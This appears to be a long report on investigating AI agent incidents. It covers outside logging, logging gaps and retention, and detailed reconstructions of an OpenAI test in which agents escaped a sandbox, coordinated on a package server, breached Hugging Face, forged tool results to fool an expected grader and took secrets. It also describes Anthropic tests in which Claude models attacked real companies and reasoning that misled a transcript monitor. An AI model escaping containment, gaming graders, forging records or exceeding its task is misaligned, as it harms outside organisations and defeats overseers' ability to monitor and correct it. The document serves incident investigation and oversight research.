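A second log, written by something the scaffold doesn't control, works much better. Dai and colleagues recorded all traffic between the scaffold and the model, every process the agent started, and every file it changed. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and ran in a sandbox, so a company whose agents use dozens of outside services would find this harder to set up.

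Few deployers get such a log with their software. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, which the framework writes itself, and the other thirteen keep no such log. Language models classified the frameworks from their source code, and models from two vendors agreed on 15 of the 16. The audit covers only the frameworks, and a deployer can add its own log outside them.

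### Five kinds of logging gap

Information can be unavailable to an investigator in five ways, and they call for different responses:

| Gap | Example | What an investigator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | SWE-agent discards a reply containing three tool calls | Look for a copy at the model provider |
| Not attributable to one agent | A mail server shows four emails from an account that a person also uses, but the agent's log has three | Check which program connected to the mail server |
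| Deleted too soon | The shop notices the missing refunds after 90 days, but the provider deleted the prompts after 30 | Ask whether anyone else kept a copy |
| Recorded but unread | A warning about bulk deletions goes to an employee who left in May | Read it now and find out who should have received it |
| Recorded but unreliable | A log ends with the model reporting that the tests passed, but the model never wrote that | Compare it with a record from another source |

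A record that nobody read is the only kind that is still complete and available after the incident. It is also the only gap that more logging can make worse, because the important warning is then one among thousands.

The email example comes from a teaching case Zhao constructed. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends, and its policy requires a separate permission server to log each approval. The agent's log is signed and passes every check, but it has no entry for the fourth email. The agent may have sent that email by another route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account.

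Another email in the case has no surviving record of approval, but the permission server lost that hour's log when the firm moved its storage. Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be a mistake, because someone may have approved the email during the missing hour. The auditor should instead report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping. If the log were complete, the lack of a recorded approval would prove that nobody had given the required approval. One email proven to be unapproved is enough to refute the firm's claim, but confirming the claim requires evidence that no email is missing.

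### Storage, privacy and retention

Recording takes hardly any time. In a test with simulated model calls, Chawla and Koul measured 23 microseconds per recorded exchange, compared with an assumed 300 milliseconds for a model call.

Saving exact inputs can take a lot of space, because the scaffold sends the whole history to the model at every step. Suppose each of 200 tool calls adds 1,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Saving every input in full would take about 20 million tokens. Saving each addition once would take about 200,000, plus the summaries, and an investigator could still rebuild every input. Dai and colleagues kept an outside log that was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked. Part of that log repeated files that two scaffolds rewrote at every step, so they put the minimum at 1.08 times.

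Privacy is a harder problem because the more useful a log is for explaining an incident, the more it contains about customers, employees and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping complete ones for investigators. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that someone could attack a company to force it to disclose confidential information in its incident report.

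Deployers can erase private content without breaking a hash chain if the chain covers only a hash of the content, as it does in *aiAuthZ*. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content and keeps the hash. An auditor can still verify that the agent made a certain request and that the system allowed it. But nobody can recover the text, so an investigator who arrives later won't know what the agent had read.

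Model providers hold another copy of prompts and responses, but their terms changed twice in 2026. In June, Anthropic began keeping this data for at least 30 days for its most capable models, then deleting it automatically unless a safety investigation or the law required otherwise. Zero-retention contracts were not available for these models, and AWS, which resells them, blocked requests to them from accounts set to zero retention.

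Large customers objected that the data retention requirement made it difficult to use the models with sensitive data. In September, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement. Anthropic says a new system will combine automated safety monitoring with the option to keep the retained data in cloud storage the customer controls. It planned to phase the system in from autumn 2026.

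Keeping the only retained copy of model calls in the customer's own storage is better for privacy but could weaken the evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and every copy matched their own log exactly. Investigators can use such copies to detect that an operator has rewritten its records, because the operator can't change the provider's copies. They lose that check when only the customer holds the data, unless the system prevents the customer from altering it.

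Some failures also take longer than thirty days to surface. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, even before anything has gone wrong. EU law requires some logs to be kept for six months, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that even this may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually. For an agent with long-term memory, the record of who wrote each note should last at least as long as the note.

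## Reconstructing what happened in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody connected the intrusion to OpenAI until a week after it ended. Each company held part of the evidence, and the agents had falsified some of OpenAI's.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, using records that OpenAI supplied. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

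OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can break into a program through one specified weakness. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact one another, but they could install software from a shared package server running Artifactory. Some of them used the server to leave each other messages, and later to reach the internet.

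### How each company detected the agents

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a group of related alerts revealed the intruder. Staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The agents put the events in order, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

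The company first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safety filters rejected the material because it contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

Hugging Face could tell from its evidence that an automated system had carried out the attack from many short-lived computing environments, but not whose system it was. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attack actually came mainly from an unreleased research model in another company's test, and that company's records contained the agents' instructions and reasoning.

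OpenAI's alert came three days later, in response to different activity. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual requests from accounts connected with the package server. The agents behind the requests were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Without this second attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the breach.

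Responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the service where OpenAI stores them. Some of these belonged to the security tool.

### What the responders preserved

Responders to an intrusion have to remove the intruder without destroying the evidence. Both companies rebuilt the machines that the agents had taken over. Rebuilding a machine cuts off the intruder's access but also erases anything nobody has copied.

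OpenAI had already faced this problem in early July, when heavy use by agents made the package server unavailable. Responders took it offline, kept its storage and started a new server with an empty message board. Wijk and colleagues saw no messages from the old board in the ten days before the change, and only one transcript from before the change. OpenAI told them they weren't missing any critical steps.

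On 20 July, OpenAI copied the area of the new server that the agents had used as their main message board. The copy held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of them had names beginning with the two letters the agents used to mark messages. Because the agents had split large files into many pieces, these 1.2 million items made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

Agents gained administrator access to the server on 13 July, a week before OpenAI made the copy, so they could have deleted or changed messages. Wijk and colleagues found agents that tried to do so but none that succeeded, and they think it unlikely that anyone altered the board in a way that matters. They could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents gained control of the machines that ran the server.

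### How three matching records linked the companies

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI had no reason yet to suspect its own agents.

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's security team traced some of the agents' activity to a storage account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The account's login details had leaked onto the internet, and the agents had used the account to store data and tools. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from this account, so they contacted Hugging Face again.

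Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the intrusion. This was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* by the software developer Willison (2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

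None of these matches would be conclusive alone. Two intruders can steal the same credentials, anyone who found the leaked login could have used the storage account, and an outsider could have sent traffic through OpenAI's server to hide its origin. But an outsider would have had to do all three, and OpenAI already knew that its agents had used the account and broken into the server. The transcripts, which contain the agents' commands and reasoning during the attack, later removed any reasonable doubt.

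A third company, JFrog, supports another part of the account. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that JFrog, which makes Artifactory, published fixes for the product and listed eight security flaws that it credited to OpenAI.

### Building a timeline

Hugging Face published a timeline in late July. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face included code and evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI's report is almost all text. Outsiders can therefore check more of Hugging Face's account.

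The two companies start their chronologies at different points. Hugging Face starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' escape and preparations. OpenAI dates the first leak from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, but its list of events goes back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the package server. How long the incident lasted depends on which of these dates is treated as its start.

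The transcripts that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated the action times from steps where an agent saw the time, for example by asking the computer for the date. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, they would place step 110 at 14:05.

To test the method, they hid known times and estimated each one from the known times on either side. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy, because most of the known times were close together. Where an agent's record contained few clock times, an estimate could be off by hours, and the worst was off by about nine. The timeline is accurate enough to show when the attack grew, but it may not show which of two agents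 made a discovery first.

### Tracing messages to runs and models

Agents labelled their messages with names they had made up, such as 38148c, and nothing stopped one agent from using another's name. On 13 July an agent did this by accident and set off an action that nobody had intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 agents had sent 429 messages signed this way. To identify the sender of any other message, an investigator has to find the tool call that posted it.

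Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched about 1,300 transcripts for their origin. They found the exact tool call for 93 messages and the probable author of another six, but could not trace the remaining one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages.

An earlier set of about 285 transcripts was much less complete. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. It later found that only a quarter of about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack could be traced to that set. A simpler search for every ExploitGym run by the two models that mentioned the message board turned up most of the missing runs. The researchers could tell that transcripts were missing because the board was a separate record of the same events.

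Once a message is linked to a run, OpenAI's records identify the model. About 95% of the agents in the attack used the research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

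### What the agents did, and why

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it.

OpenAI and the independent researchers explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. The agents also expected an automatic grader to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. In the researchers' account, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

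Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI model classified these motives, and the researchers had no time to check its classifications carefully. Most agents apparently had both motives, so the two explanations overlap. OpenAI was not using a grader of this kind, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

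Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. The researchers found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but found none that tried.

### How falsified records weakened the evidence

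The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain a faked tool call. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

All the fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. But their search missed some, including one by the agent that had started the main message board, and a more careful forgery would have been harder to find. The researchers saw no sign of extensive forgery and think they would have noticed some intermediate attempts if there had been any. That is reasonable, but it doesn't prove there was none.

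OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This can be reconciled with the 96 transcripts if OpenAI means that no agent edited a log entry after the software had written it. The software accurately recorded what the tool returned, but the agent had arranged for the tool to return something false.

The reasoning traces were more useful because the agents hardly tried to disguise them. The agents often wrote openly that they wanted to deceive the grader. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning and found none.

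Some activity is missing because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which wiped the most recent part of the transcript, and because some transcripts end too early. The researchers estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

They also had far too much material to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and it made mistakes. It missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.

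The analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the incident, so its judgement is questionable. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second review, it excused the agent partly because other agents on the board had approved. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account of the agents may be too charitable, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception by the analyst. The figures for messages and participants are probably sound because they depend less on judgement, but the findings about motives and concealment should be treated with more caution.

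### The human decisions, in order

OpenAI names no individuals, but its report contains enough to set out what people decided and roughly what they knew.

| When | What people decided or did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | Included tasks that no model had ever solved, 198 out of 898 | The creators of ExploitGym had said that some tasks might be impossible |
| Before the tests | Switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity | They wanted to measure the models' full ability |
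| Before the tests | Gave many runs the same credential for the package server | Agents needed the server to install software |
| Before the tests | Monitored the reasoning of internal coding agents, but not of agents in tests like these | OpenAI already had the technology |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | It had observed both directly |
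| 27 June | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | Responders had traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and a route into the network |
| 5–7 July | Staff repaired the package server and restarted the tests | Responders had found that someone had gained administrator control of it, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or see its significance |

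Together, the decisions made before the tests gave persistent agents a strong reason to cheat and a shared place to organise it, although each decision is easy to defend on its own. Testing a model's full ability makes little sense with the filters on, and an unsolved task can show that a new model is better than the last. The unsolved tasks were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so leaving them out would probably have removed much of the reason to cheat.

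The share of ExploitGym tasks that are impossible is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators estimate it at 30–40%, which is higher than the share that no model has solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have obtained correct flags for some tasks in ways the creators did not intend.

To test how much the setup mattered, OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the scaffold and standing instructions that its customers' coding agents use, and the tendency to break into infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its previous level. The result is preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the scaffold and the instructions together, it does not show which caused the drop. It is still the best evidence that a human choice about the setup contributed to the incident.

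The shared credential let agents create the first message board without having to break in. In mid-May, during training, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents with the same access found notes like this and began to reply. OpenAI removed the credential from new runs in early July, but agents soon found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt server.

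The team that saw the signs in late May probably had the best chance to prevent the incident. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Its later review found that training had rewarded the model for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that the model probed its surroundings more often as training continued. Acting in May might have changed what the model learned as well as ending a few bad runs.

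The advice on 27 June is harder to excuse than the silence in May, because by then responders had identified the message board and the route into the network. In fairness to the on-call staff, an alert about hacking is easy to dismiss during a hacking test, but nobody has published their reasons.

Before the restart on 7 July, responders had blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator access and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. But the agents were still looking for ways around the server, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. The earliest run in Wijk and colleagues' transcripts had started about three hours earlier.

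The people who approved the restart might have decided differently if they had known what the responders knew on 27 June, information the company had held for ten days.

### Whether today's monitor would have prevented it

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were on the internet for three days before the breach and wrote down what they were doing in plain words.

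The claim also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI expanded the monitor after studying this incident. A better test would be an incident that nobody had studied when the monitor was built. OpenAI has not published how many false alarms the monitor would have raised over the same period, so the risk of alert fatigue is unknown.

Somebody would also have had to act on an earlier alert. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, and on 19 July more than five hours passed before anyone began to stop the tests. Even at that pace, a day's warning would have been enough, but only if the responders had decided to stop the tests.

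OpenAI's new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the monitor. When the monitor raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders had confirmed that the 27 June alert was genuine, so under this rule they would have had to pause the run. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

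### What remains unexplained

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably ended the runs, but do not know what it was. The attack lost most of its force then, a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. If a person or a routine process at OpenAI stopped those runs, OpenAI limited the damage without knowing it.

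Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents and did not answer her question about it. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions made clear that the agents should use only the specified weakness. Without the wording, outsiders cannot judge whether a different prompt would have kept more agents within that limit.

The largest gap in the account is how OpenAI handled the early warnings. OpenAI has not said whether the team that saw the message board in May told anyone, why on-call staff thought the run could continue in June, or who approved the restart in July. Wijk and colleagues could not fill this gap because their study did not cover the events in May or OpenAI's own response. OpenAI accepts that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

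## Testing why an agent acted in the Anthropic incidents

A timeline like the one for the Hugging Face attack shows the order of events, but not which events affected the outcome. To find out, an investigator has to ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. Researchers have tried to automate answering this question for individual steps of a transcript. Anthropic investigated a version of the question after Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests.

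### What makes a step decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the agent's action at step t with a correct one, keep every earlier step, and let the later steps follow correctly from the change. If the new run is τ′, the mistake at step t was decisive when

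**Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0**

A run can contain several decisive errors, in which case the paper blames the earliest.

The bicycle shop's agent made at least three mistakes. It guessed that a company email address marked a test record, checked the guess on only ten records, and sent the delete command without asking the analyst. Correcting any one would have saved the 31 employees' records, so under the rule the blame falls on the earliest mistake, the guess. It can't fall on the engineer who reused an old account, because that choice was not a step in the run.

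*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under this definition, the checker is at fault, because the run could still have succeeded until then. An investigator using the earliest-error rule would blame the agent that invented the fact, so two investigators could agree on everything that happened and still blame different agents.

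Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems to test whether software can find decisive errors. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. A language model that read each log all at once correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases. Reading step by step was better for finding the exact step where the decisive error occurred, but succeeded only 14.2% of the time.

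### How well software finds decisive steps in 2026

Newer methods do much better on the same runs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how information passes from one step to the next before assigning blame, and finds the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When cases. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reaches 46.7% with a cheaper method that gives the model only the steps connected to the final result. Switching to the more powerful Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not improve this result (46.2%), so which steps the model sees may matter more than how powerful the model is.

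The step that caused a failure is harder to find in longer runs. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, and their best method found the exact step in 24.1% of them.

| Test set | Failed runs | Source of the errors | Best exact-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | The agents' own mistakes | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text sample | 300 | Researchers planted them | 80.3% |
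| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | 220 | The agents' own mistakes | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | The agents' own mistakes | 24.1% |

The 80.3%, also from Deng and colleagues, is the least informative figure in the table. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro gets its labels by adding an error to a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then fails. This makes the cause certain, but the planted error can leave traces that have nothing to do with diagnosis.

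Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such traces. In one group of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. A rule that always picked the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time, even though it ignored what the reasoning said. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. An investigator therefore couldn't rely on such a score when choosing a tool for a real incident.

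Software is better at recognising what kind of mistake occurred than at finding the step where it occurred. *VERSE* (2026) reports a test of one system on 1,354 runs, each with one planted fault. The system's candidates included the right type of fault 98.7% of the time, but it named the exact step only 36.9% of the time.

People also disagree about the exact step. When two annotators independently labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Two experts settled the disagreements, so the benchmark's correct answers depend partly on judgement. A score of 24.1% is low, but even a system that always matched one annotator would often disagree with another.

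Fuller transcripts improved exact-step accuracy much more than replay did. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the transcripts, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. Letting the software re-run the system from suspicious steps raised it from 30% to 33.3%.

Some failures have no decisive action. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines tasks scored by the final state of a database. In most of the failures, the agent made no harmful change but left out something it should have done, so the researchers had to label the point where it gave up. The cause may also lie outside the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out faults in the test and its environment before blaming the agent, which is sensible in the Anthropic case too.

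### Re-running a step to test its effect

Most of these methods use only the transcript. *Causal Agent Replay* tests a step by resampling it. The software restores the run to just before the step, has the model choose again many times, and measures how often the harm still occurs. In the paper's example, a support agent issues a refund because of a planted instruction in a customer's message. The refund command only carries out a decision the model made one step earlier, so blaming the command would miss that decision.

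Resampling an early step also makes the model redo every later step, so a harmless early step can look important. The paper therefore places the cause at the last step where resampling still makes a measurable difference.

Harm can also require two mistakes together, as in one of the paper's constructed tests, where each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the software runs it again. Re-running either step alone lowers the chance of harm from 100% to 30%, a drop of 70 percentage points. Re-running both lowers it to 9%, a drop of 91 points, which is less than the 140 points the two separate drops add up to.

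The paper divides those 91 points using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be fixed. Fixing a step first lowers the chance by 70 points, and fixing it second lowers it by only 21, because the other fix has already brought it down to 30%, so each step gets about 45 points. The paper tested its methods only on artificial cases with known causes, but real incidents, including Anthropic's, often have two causes that were both necessary.

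### Four incidents and the search for more

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began to search its own security tests for anything similar. In these tests, built by a contractor called Irregular, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet.

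According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and had found three incidents by the next day. It reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing the report on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The automated search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR's planned independent review, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. Software looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases again is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones the search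 would miss.

| Model | What went wrong with its task | What it did outside the test | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Entered another organisation's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information | It used up its budget of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag on the fictional company's system | Attacked a real company with almost the same name; in one run it downloaded user records and deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
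| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that required publishing software on the internet | Put malicious software in a public registry, where 15 outside systems installed it, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Searched for other targets and entered one company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

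Each of the seven runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found no sign that the models worked together, tried to hide what they had done or pursued any goal beyond finding the flag.

### The human choices behind the tests

Anthropic's reports identify four human failures that applied to the tests in general:

- Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither company knew that the test machines were connected.
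- Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.
- Neither company carefully checked every network connection before the tests began.
- Neither company read the logs in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts after the runs had finished.

Other choices affected particular runs. Irregular gave a fictional company a name that a real website was using. Someone set the research model's target to switch off after 24 hours, although the run could continue without it. Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when it lost its target, but Anthropic's scaffold was misconfigured and the stop command did not work, so the model tried seven more times. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure what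 the models could do.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended. If so, the open connection was decisive in much the same sense as a mistake in a transcript, although it existed before any of the models acted. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to state that the models did not "escape" from a sealed environment, because a misunderstanding had left it open. Irregular told Axios that it was still investigating, so the published account of the misunderstanding comes only from Anthropic.

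The open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked those systems. To investigate why, Anthropic read the models' reasoning, asked them questions, resampled the runs with edited evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It studied the three incidents from its July report in depth and made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth.

### Reading the reasoning

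A reasoning trace is faithful if it gives the considerations that led to the action. A clear and consistent trace can still be unfaithful.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that a website's defences looked like those of the real internet. It then wrote that publishing its software there would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but concluded that it was probably in a simulation. It interpreted later evidence the same way. When security companies' scanners installed the software, for example, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

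Anthropic tested whether the evidence supported this reading. It showed each tool output from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

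Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence when it was shown nothing else. But the gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies were asked a direct question and had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access. A person who had read that prompt might also have assumed at first that the systems were fake. This excuse becomes weaker as a run goes on, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions without systematically testing its assumption. The research model did run tests, and its gap was smaller. It treated 31% of the evidence from that period as real, compared with 66% for fresh copies.

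A persuasive reasoning trace can also mislead its reviewer. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts afterward, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

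Removing the reasoning does not always help. The same monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. Investigators would benefit from reviewing a transcript both with and without its reasoning.

### Asking the model

Anthropic also cut the transcripts off at many points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish its software, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and when the model published the software, around action 1,400, it was close to zero. It rose to about 40% after the scaffold compacted the history a second time. An investigator who asked at only one of these points could have reached a very different conclusion from one who asked at another.

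Mythos 5's answers also varied with the wording of the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. When the model conceded some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%.

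Opus 4.7 gave contradictory answers about whether it was authorised to access the real company's system. When first asked, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no permission. The first answer might suggest that it made an honest mistake. The later concession may not show that it knowingly acted without permission, because the follow-up question hinted at the answer and a model may concede a point simply because someone presses it.

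An agent's account can even be wrong about plain facts. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent said that it had panicked and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin disproved the second claim by restoring the data with Replit's rollback feature, but he had no similar way to check whether the agent had panicked. The "confession" of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database has the same weakness.

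### Resampling with edited evidence

To resample, Anthropic restored a run to a chosen point, changed something the model could see, and let the run continue many times. If the model's behaviour changed, the edited item probably mattered. This method doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own actions.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 at the moment just before it committed to publishing its software. When Anthropic added signs that the systems were real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead with publishing in about 45% of runs, roughly as often as without the added signs. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the model attacked real systems only because it thought they were fake.

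When Anthropic added a line explicitly saying that the target was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never used its original route to publish the software. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder that the model should touch only the systems named in its task. The effect depended on how recently the model had seen it:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
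|---|---|
| Last thing in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic describes a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. It found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

These figures cast doubt on the July report's claim that the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were off limits. A limit in the opening prompt would soon have been hundreds of turns old. But the models would have read it before committing to a plan, and Anthropic tested the reminder only near harmful actions. The experiment does show that a written limit is much less reliable than blocking the connection.

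For Opus 4.7, the missing limit seems to have mattered more. The model had written that the company was real, and extra evidence of this made almost no difference. It acted against the company's system in 67% of replays with the extra evidence, compared with 69% without it. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read from the system and changed nothing. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Of the four human failures, the lack of stated limits therefore has the strongest experimental link to this model's behaviour.

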